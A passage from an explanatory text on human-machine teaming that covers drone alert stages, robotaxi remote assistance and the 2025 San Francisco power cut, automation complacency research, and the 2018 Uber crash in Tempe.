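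Operators can also know things that no sensor on the vehicle could detect. They may have heard that a parade starts at noon, that the fire service has closed a street or that twenty other vehicles have just requested help with the same problem. But an operator who responds only to requests may never realize that this information affects a particular vehicle. Someone has to be responsible for passing it on before the vehicle reaches the hazard.

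### Staged alerts for drones

Detect-and-avoid equipment looks out for other aircraft and keeps a drone clear of them, as a pilot on board would. Because aircraft can often detect each other from far away, the equipment can divide an encounter into stages and give the remote pilot less to do as time runs out. DO-365, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA, sets out such stages for larger drones that share airspace with crewed aircraft. In the standard's basic form, a drone should stay what pilots call "well clear" of other aircraft, which means about 4,000 feet away horizontally or 450 feet vertically, with an extra margin for fast approaches.

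| Stage | Situation | Machine | Remote pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Another aircraft is nearby, with no conflict | Detects it and shows its position | Keeps an eye on the traffic |
| Preventive alert | The aircraft will pass fairly close in height | Shows which manoeuvres would create a conflict | Avoids those manoeuvres |
| Corrective alert | The drone will stop being well clear in roughly a minute | Shows headings and heights that would avoid this | Chooses a manoeuvre and agrees it with air traffic control |
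| Warning alert | Roughly half a minute remains | Shows the remaining ways out | Manoeuvres at once and tells air traffic control afterwards |
| Collision avoidance, if fitted | A collision is close | Issues a specific command and, in some systems, carries it out | Follows the command or monitors the manoeuvre |

The corrective alert comes 30 seconds before the warning. In that time, an aircraft closing at 100 metres per second comes about 3 kilometres nearer, and the pilot can ask a controller whether a left turn would lead towards a third aircraft that the drone's equipment may not have detected. The pilot has no time to do this after the warning. By the final stage, link delay and the pilot's reaction time may use up whatever time is left, which is also why Auto GCAS acts by itself.

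Small delivery drones carry lighter sensors and usually detect other aircraft later, so the drone has to handle more of the encounter itself. The response can begin only after the other aircraft is detected, which is harder if it does not broadcast its position. Equipment designed to detect aircraft may give no alert for a bird.

### Advice and remote driving in robotaxis

Hazards on city streets can rarely be detected a minute ahead, so robotaxi companies leave the urgent ones to the vehicle and the rest to remote staff.

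In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff assist autonomous vehicles. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, replied that a truck should remain safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Every company except Tesla let its staff advise the vehicle but not drive it.

Waymo, whose robotaxis operate in several US cities, says that its vehicles request help when they meet something ambiguous, and that its staff do not watch them for problems. Software passes each request to an agent with the right certification, who might confirm what the vehicle has detected or suggest a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the vehicle resolves most questions by itself before the answer arrives. The vehicle can also reject a suggestion or delay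 acting on it. In one case, it held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a vehicle has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

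Tesla's remote operators also wait for a request, either from the car or from a passenger. They can give advice, change the car's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards and restart its systems. If all this fails, they may drive it. Tesla's letter allows an operator to take control at 2 mph or less and then drive at up to 10 mph, but another passage requires the car to be stationary before the operator takes control.

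| | Waymo, 17 February 2026 | Tesla, 26 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual role of remote staff | Advice on request | Advice and simple commands on request |
| Direct driving | None, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Staff on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| Fleet | More than 3,000 vehicles | Not disclosed |
| Locations | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
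| Median one-way delay | About 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not disclosed |
| Frequency of requests | Withheld | Withheld |

Remote driving is useful when a stopped car has become a hazard. If a car is blocking a fire engine and the car's software cannot interpret the scene, an operator who can only advise may have to send someone to collect the car. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff.

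A disadvantage of remote driving is that the car's movements depend on the data link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph but only 27 centimetres at 2 mph. Tesla says it verifies the connection's quality before the car accepts commands, but without delay figures nobody outside the company can judge how much margin this leaves.

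Remote advice tolerates delay better than remote driving because the vehicle can check the advice against current conditions. This check can fail, as when a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Even so, Waymo's use of advice seems safer than remote driving for a moving vehicle. There is a good case for slow, limited remote driving when a vehicle is stationary in the wrong place, and Waymo seems to partly agree, since it has a 2 mph tool for remote driving.

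### Staffing and what the companies withhold

Waymo's figures work out at one agent on duty for about 43 vehicles, the ratio in the earlier queueing example. The real workload could be lower, since some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any moment, or higher, since the 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, according to the company's public statement on remote assistance (Waymo, 2026). That team deals with collisions, the police and towing, so its members may not be free to answer ordinary questions.

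Calculating a waiting time from the ratio requires knowing how often vehicles ask for help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo called the numbers a trade secret and argued that people would learn little about its vehicles from them, because so many requests need no answer. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects companies keep such figures private because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

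Waymo has a point about the raw count, but that is a reason to publish the number that matters for safety, which is how often a vehicle stands still in traffic until somebody answers. Motional, another of the seven, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests its software has improved at passing them, although the percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

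California requires companies with driverless permits to report stops of two minutes or more when a vehicle needs help to proceed. Tesla does not report such stops for its ride service there because the state treats the service as human driving with Level 2 assistance, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Tesla's remote operators in Palo Alto back up its Austin service, which Tesla (2026) described as autonomous in comments to the California Public Utilities Commission. The public therefore gets less information about Tesla than about the other companies, even though Tesla's remote staff have more control than theirs.

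### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the vehicles passed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day and sent requests faster than the agents could answer them.

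At a hearing on 9 January Waymo declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released figures three weeks later in a CPUC filing, Waymo (2026). The city's account followed in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence:

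| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and find a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some vehicles because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo vehicle and arrives 40 minutes late |
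| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a vehicle that is blocking a fire crew |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives more reports of stopped vehicles than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the vehicle in the remaining cases, which the city puts at up to 64. Waymo notes that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. The filing does not count these separately, so the total is an upper limit on the stops caused by waiting for an agent.

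The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved Waymo vehicles blocking public transport. The true number was probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars. The effects of the stopped vehicles are also hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Stopping to ask for help was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but not when hundreds of cars might do it on the same evening. If a quarter of the 829 vehicles had asked at once, they would have sent 207 requests. At the February staffing level, that is three for every agent on duty, including those busy with other cities. Waymo bases its staffing on past requests by city and time of day, a method that cannot predict a rare event that makes all the vehicles in an area ask the same question.

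Stopping, the cars' usual fallback, also made matters worse, because a stationary car in a junction can hold up an ambulance. Whether a stop counts as a minimal risk condition therefore depends on where the vehicle stops and how many others have stopped nearby.

The power cut strained several safeguards at once. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), it affected traffic lights, mobile networks and Waymo's own buildings. The hotline for first responders was also overloaded. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

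Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure (Fortune, 2025). The timing largely supports him, since the requests rose five hours after the first signals went dark and the company took almost another hour to suspend the service. A person following the news could have predicted the surge earlier than any single car. But the backlog does not explain everything, because a vehicle was already in the firefighters' way at 14:20, when Waymo says its fleet had no notable trouble with dark signals.

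The city's warnings also failed to keep the streets clear during the fire. At 17:32 and 17:37, the city sent messages telling automated vehicle companies, including Waymo, to avoid the area. At 17:43 a Waymo vehicle was fully blocking a nearby street, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a whole region as having no power. Vehicles there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a Waymo manager told city officials, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

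This division of work is sensible because a person or a central system detects the regional hazard once and each vehicle resolves its own junction. It should shorten the queue considerably. But it also means that fewer people check the vehicles' decisions when junctions are most disorderly, and a mistaken regional message would affect every vehicle that receives it. The change also helps little after an earthquake that damages each street differently.

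Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described another safeguard in its letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. This works whatever the cause of the overload, provided the vehicles can leave the road without asking for help.

### Rules after the power cut

San Francisco asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises, and data on where vehicles stop and for how long. In response to the CPUC's questions, Waymo said the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because the company had already identified improvements. Waymo apologised at a city hearing for the disruption. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo and the city also agreed at the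 hearing that companies rely too heavily on first responders to move disabled vehicles.

The city's request is reasonable even if Waymo's changes work, because those changes deal with the hazard that has already occurred and the city wants preparation for others. Dispatchers had already struggled to get help from the hotline on 8 June 2025, six months before the power cut.

Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, moved California law partway towards the city's position. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies will need local technicians who can attend incidents, and must notify local governments of systemwide failures. The law also sets rules for remote drivers' locations and licences, expands reporting, and allows local penalties for blocking emergency operations.

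Federal rules are less advanced. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. On 30 July NHTSA opened a public docket for new guidance that will cover remote assistance and encounters with first responders. In its strategy of 3 September, the Department of Transportation promises an early consultation on performance standards, but the strategy creates no binding duties.

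Most of the California requirements do not take effect until 1 July 2028. Fleets may be much larger by then, since NHTSA has allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

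## How the team performs when the machine fails

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's vehicles at least sent requests for help. Many failures produce no request, so the operator has to notice the failure before dealing with it, often after the machine has worked well for months.

### What the operator can notice

In a human-machine team, a machine fails when it does not do what the team depends on it to do, even if no component has broken. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform, and review three aviation events that challenge narrow definitions. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasizes displays, because a flight crew needs to understand the automation both when it fails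 and when it works as designed but a safety event still follows.

The operator usually sees the signs of a failure before its cause. The table sorts failures of the driverless shuttle by those signs.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the operator can notice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced failure | The radar stops working and the shuttle raises an alert | The alert, and perhaps which part has failed | Acting in the time left |
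| Silent failure | The steering software follows an old lane marking, without an alert | Only the shuttle's drift, if the operator is watching the road | Realising that anything is wrong |
| Gradual degradation | Dirt on a camera shortens its range a little every day | Slightly later braking, which shows up best in records kept over weeks | Deciding when a small change has become a hazard |
| Confident wrong output | The software labels a person lying in the road as a plastic bag, with 97% confidence | A mismatch between the label and the camera image | Overruling a machine that is usually right |

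The boundaries between kinds of failure depend partly on the operator. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that a purely visual warning is effectively silent if the driver is looking somewhere else. A failure can also change from one kind to another. For example, an autopilot may compensate for ice building up on the wings until it can no longer control the aircraft, and then disconnect with an alarm. The pilot learns of the gradual problem only then, when the aircraft is already hard to fly.

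Confident wrong output is particularly misleading because it gives the operator a reason not to look.

### Why recovery gets harder as reliability rises

As a machine becomes more reliable, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this the automation conundrum. The best documented of its several causes is that people check a reliable machine less.

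Complacency means checking a machine less often than its failures and their consequences warrant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment in 1993. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. Participants caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. When engine monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

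That last result suggests that complacency has more to do with competing work than with laziness. An operator with three tasks will give the least attention to the one that seems to need the least supervision. This is sensible up to a point, but it is hard to say when it becomes complacency, and after an accident it is tempting to call whatever the operator was doing complacent.

Situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, also weakens. An operator who decides when a shuttle should overtake has to know about the traffic behind it. If the software decides, the operator doesn't need that knowledge until the software fails. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators who move from direct control to monitoring can lose manual skills and feel less in control and more distant from the system. It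 compares this detachment with mind wandering, in which attention drifts from the task to unrelated concerns.

Operators get less practice at handling failures as machines become more reliable. An operator who works 1,500 hours a year with a machine that fails every 100 hours deals with 15 failures a year. If the machine fails every 10,000 hours, the operator deals with one failure in nearly seven years. The remaining failures also tend to be unusual, because engineers have already fixed the common ones.

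A more reliable machine is still usually safer. Suppose a machine fails ten times in 10,000 hours and the operator misses 10% of the failures, leaving one unresolved. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable but the operator then misses half of the failures, an average of 0.5 remain unresolved over the same period, half as many as before. An analyst who assumed that the operator would still miss only 10% would expect 0.1, and so underestimate the unresolved failures by a factor of five.

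### The degree-of-automation trade-off

Return-to-manual performance is how well people do a task when the automation that normally does it stops or makes a mistake. It seems to get worse as the degree of automation (DOA) rises. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

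For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by the results people achieved. They then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
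| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery from failures. The workload result is the least consistent, because two of the 12 studies found a strong effect in the opposite direction.

The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across that boundary, the tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, based on at most six studies. This is plausibly because people who choose the action themselves have to stay aware of the situation. In the earlier table of allocations for an obstacle, the boundary lies between "machine detects, operator resolves" and "machine proposes, operator consents". A consent step may therefore protect awareness less than it appears to, because the operator no longer has to work out what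 to do.

Tau measures how consistently one condition beat another, but not by how much. The researchers also counted a difference only if it was statistically significant, so they could easily have missed effects in small studies. In 14 of the 18 studies, the participants were students.

### Silent steering failures

Mole and colleagues measured how much time drivers have left when they respond to a silent failure. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car that steered itself round a bend at 8 metres per second (18 mph). In every 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and no alert sounded. The error had 28 versions, which would take the car off the road after 2.2 seconds to nearly 20 seconds. Each person completed 192 trials, half of them while counting target letters they heard.

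On average, without the listening task, the drivers' responses followed a simple rule, in seconds:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

If the car would leave the road 2.2 seconds after the failure, a typical driver took over with 1.1 seconds left. If it would take 4.7 seconds, the driver took over with 2 seconds left. Slower failures are safer, but drivers use nearly two-thirds of each extra second before they respond. This may be because drivers react to the error that has built up over time, so a small error has to last longer before they act.

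The car left the road in only nine trials. The listening task cut the remaining time by about 0.1 seconds, made responses somewhat more variable and weakened the first steering correction by around 12%.

To estimate the risk for other drivers, the researchers simulated people who varied as much as the participants, and counted a road departure if less than half a second remained at takeover. With two seconds available, 1.3% of failures ended in a departure, or 4.4% with the listening task. These percentages are for people who knew that a failure was coming, had no other traffic to deal with and had practised dozens of times. A driver surprised by a first failure might well need another second, which in the model would take the car out of its lane in more than 75% of failures on typical British rural and motorway bends.

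Mole and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound. The simulator lacked movement and engine sounds, which might help a real driver notice a failure sooner, but these cues seem unlikely to make up for the missing surprise.

Variation in each driver's own responses accounted for about 61% of the predicted spread in the time left, and differences between drivers accounted for about 35%. Selecting people with fast reactions would therefore leave most of the spread.

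### Conflicts that the automation missed

In the Leeds experiment, every trial contained a failure. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that made failures rarer and compared two degrees of automation. The researchers trained 204 students on an air traffic control simulation in which aircraft on converging paths might pass too close to each other. The students completed three half-hour scenarios with 30 such conflicts in total.

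Half of the participants had automation that highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude. They had to decide which pairs were really in conflict and then move one of the aircraft. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself and logged what it had done. Both versions handled the same 24 conflicts and missed the same six, which participants had to find and resolve unaided.

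The group with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. An aircraft at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the minimum separation of 5 miles. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved. The experiment therefore supports the trade-off for speed, although it is inconclusive about accuracy. A 12-second delay may not matter when a conflict is minutes away, but the shuttle in the earlier example would have hit its obstacle long before 12 seconds had passed.

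Less automation also had a drawback. Participants who had less of it intervened more often when two aircraft were going to pass safely, perhaps because the highlighting included near misses.

Every three minutes, participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a person rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a conflict the automation missed fell by a factor of 1.75. The same increase in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.4. Surprisingly, higher trust than usual was associated with better odds, possibly because participants had learned to predict where the automation would fail. In a 2022 study by the same group, which used the automation that resolved conflicts, higher trust was associated with slower responses, but the new experiment did not reproduce that result. Griffiths and colleagues want more research,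 including tests with experts in realistic settings, before anyone relies on such ratings.

### The dispute over professional operators

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with guidance from a computerised system, which had a manual version and three more automated ones. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Crews handled failures no worse when there was more automation, but their workload did not fall, as had been expected.

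Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work. They had already questioned whether the existing performance data were suitable for design decisions in complex settings in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the help from automation stops or is wrong. Their most important point was that a valve in the plant would fail to close, but the system guiding the crew kept working. More help from a working system could well make a valve failure easier to manage.

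They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked crews how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Only eight crews worked in each ordering of the conditions, which may have been too few to reveal a difference. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

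In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. They are right that the evidence in the 2014 meta-analysis comes mostly from students doing simple tasks. Three of its 18 studies used experts, and it found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three studies are too few to be sure.

Differences in what failed probably best explain the conflicting results on failure performance. Expertise may also contribute, because a licensed operator knows how the plant should behave and can use that knowledge to check the automation. A crew has several people who can notice a problem, and real control rooms give them other reasons to keep track of the plant. A student in a laboratory task may have little left to think about once the main job is automated.

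An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the licensed crews and the simulator but making the guidance system recommend a wrong step. Until someone runs that experiment, designers have good reason to expect slower recovery when the machine both detects hazards and chooses the response, but they can't use the 12 seconds measured with students as an estimate for professionals.

### The crash in Tempe

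On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
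| 5.2 s | The lidar, a laser sensor, detects her, and the software classifies her as an unknown stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software treats her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and steering round her is no longer possible |
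| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds and the car begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors had therefore detected Herzberg in good time. At 44 mph, a car that slows at 7 m/s² has to start braking about 1.4 seconds before it would reach an obstacle, which left around 4.2 seconds to recognise the hazard and respond. For most of that time, the software failed to predict her path correctly. It was not designed to consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could treat a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, some of them stationary.

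Even when the software recognised the emergency, it did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because false alarms were making the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. By a rough calculation, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact might have halved the speed at which the car hit her.

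The Auto GCAS developers also worried about unnecessary interventions, but their system waits only until the last moment when it can still save the aircraft. Uber's delay could last past the point when the car could still avoid a collision.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched them off while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

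The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Cabin video showed that she spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency.

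Uber had assumed the operator would make up for whatever the software could not handle. But the car gave her no useful alert, and she had driven the route many times. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had mainly recorded data, but could also watch the road and notice a distracted colleague. A camera recorded the cabin, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators, began monitoring their attention in real time, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking system on.

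The operator got no warning of the failure until a fifth of a second before impact. She is still responsible for watching a show while supervising a test car. But the 1993 experiment had shown 25 years earlier that people stop checking a system that seems reliable when they have something else to do, so Uber had good reason to plan for this lapse in attention.

### Countermeasures

#### Displays of machine confidence

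The review by van de Merwe and colleagues found encouraging but inconsistent evidence for displays that show what the machine is doing and why. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) also reports benefits from such transparency with an imperfect air traffic control aid. Showing only a confidence figure has helped less, both in the coloured-dot experiments and in the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations described earlier.

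A confidence display is most useful when the machine can detect that its information is poor, as with a dirty camera. It does not help when the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong output. The Tempe data suggest that it would be better to monitor how often the classification of an object changes. A car could slow down whenever its classification of an approaching object keeps changing, without waiting for the operator to read a display. Engineers would first have to find out how often this happens with harmless objects.

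#### Practice with failures

Operators who have seen the machine fail in training check it more thoroughly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found this in 2008 with a fault-diagnosis aid, although the training reduced complacency without eliminating it. None of the 18 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, so their participants may have been less prepared than well-trained operators.

Regular simulator sessions can also replace some of the practice that operators lose when a machine is reliable. The sessions should include silent failures and plausible wrong answers, because people who hear an alarm at the start of every exercise learn to wait for alarms. In *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, Casner and Hutchins (2019) use aviation's experience to propose minimum training for drivers of partially automated cars. Pilots needed to know more about how the automation works than expected,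 and the automation sometimes distracted them.

Too many failures in training might also make people stop relying on the machine. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) studied 54 people in an online game with a robot partner. Participants whose robot failed trusted it less and became less trustworthy partners themselves.

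#### Active tasks for the operator

Experimental evidence directly supports giving the operator part of the work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), participants in a simulated combat task responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them than when the computer did everything. This is consistent with the air traffic experiment, in which the group with less automation recovered faster.

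The task has to involve the function that might fail. Listening for letters kept the Leeds drivers busy, but they were later to take over. The task also has to be light, because participants in the air traffic experiment were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload was higher. The shuttle's operator might choose when to overtake parked vehicles on quiet streets, which requires attention to the road, unlike pressing a button every minute to prove that they are awake.

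#### Independent monitors

An independent monitor is a second system or person that checks the machine without relying on its conclusions. It is the most convincing countermeasure for hazards that leave no time for a person to react, because it does not depend on the operator's vigilance. Volvo's braking system would have been such a monitor in Tempe, and the simulations suggest it would probably have prevented the death. But simulations are weaker evidence than tests on the road, and Volvo was assessing its own product.

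An independent monitor needs its own sensors, or at least its own way of interpreting sensor data, and the authority to act. If it only alerts a distracted operator, the team again depends on that person. It will also sometimes brake when there is no hazard or conflict with the main software, which is partly why Uber switched off Volvo's system. Engineers have to resolve such conflicts before the vehicle goes on the road.

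A camera that tracks gaze can monitor the operator. In Tempe, it could have raised an alarm well before the crash, since the operator looked down repeatedly during the trip. It is less useful for detecting distraction when the operator's eyes stay on the road. The Leeds drivers had little to look at besides the simulated road, but listening for letters still delayed their response.

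## Foreseeable human error

The Tempe operator's lapse of attention was a foreseeable error, because Uber could have expected it of ordinary operators without knowing who would make it or when. Designers may expect an error because people have made it with similar machines, because the job needs faster responses or longer concentration than people can manage, or because the wrong way of doing the job is the easiest. A foreseeable error can still be rare. If remote operators answer 10,000 questions from vehicles every day and get one in 10,000 wrong, the company should expect about one wrong answer a day.

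### Slips, mistakes and violations

The most common classification of errors comes from the psychologist James Reason. In a slip, someone intends the right action but carries out a different one. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. In a violation, the person deliberately breaks a rule, usually without meaning harm.

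Suppose the driverless shuttle from the earlier examples asks a remote operator whether the traffic light ahead is green. The light is red, but the operator answers "yes". The right countermeasure depends on the kind of error.

| Error | What the operator did | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Saw the red light but pressed the wrong button | Buttons further apart, and a confirmation step for "yes" |
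| Lapse | Meant to check a second camera, took another request and forgot | A reminder that stays on the screen until the check is done |
| Mistake | Looked at the light for the next lane | A marker on the light that applies to the shuttle |
| Violation | Skipped the video that the rules require, to meet a response-time target | A more generous target |

Companies often respond to slips, lapses, mistakes and violations with more training, which helps mainly with mistakes. Experts still make slips, partly because they perform familiar actions with little conscious attention. Punishing an operator for a violation achieves little if the next operator has to meet the same target.

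### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Victor Riley proposed a second classification, of the ways people deal with automation. Use means choosing to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, as the Tempe operator did. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when F-16 pilots switched off warning systems that had given too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who work with it. An example is a manager who gives one operator forty vehicles to watch because the vehicles seldom fail.

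The two classifications overlap, since misuse can be either a mistake or a violation. An operator who stops watching the road because they overestimate the software makes a mistake, while one who knows the software's limits and looks away anyway commits a violation. Abuse often causes the other problems, since an operator supervising forty vehicles has little choice but to trust most of them.

Bystanders can also rely too much on a machine. In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner suggest that people near an autonomous system may take more risks once they trust it to protect them. A pedestrian might step in front of a robotaxi because robotaxis have always stopped before. The engineers describe their paper as speculative, but designers can easily check for this behaviour by comparing how people cross in front of driverless and ordinary cars.

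### An incomprehensible recommendation

The same machine fault can lead to either misuse or disuse. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) illustrate this with an invented example from air traffic control. The three, who work for the British company Synoptix, want designers to look for such problems before building the system.

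In this method, the analyst draws the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes. Each lane contains a repeating loop of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting. The analyst marks every point where information or a command passes from one lane to the other, and asks what could go wrong there. The analyst starts with a general list of possible failures, such as a small change in the input producing a very different output, performance collapsing near the edge of the operational design domain, or the person using the output in a way the designer did not intend. The analyst then adapts each failure to the application and traces its causes and effects.

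In the example, software recommends changes to an airport's runway schedule. An aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and both the controller and the software work out where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller can accept the software's recommendation or follow their own plan. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller with a heavy workload missed an opportunity to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency.

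If the controller cannot understand the recommendation, the time spent trying cancels out the benefit of the software. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore all recommendations, including good ones, which is disuse. Alternatively, the controller may follow the recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse. Larwood and colleagues suggest that the problem may come from unusual data at the edge of the software's domain or from a landing sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in the data.

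The second cause is easier to fix. If two aircraft are due to reach the runway within seconds of each other, every radar update might reverse their order. The software could keep the existing order unless changing it would save at least, say, a minute. The first cause is harder to fix because the software may not detect that it has reached the edge of its domain.

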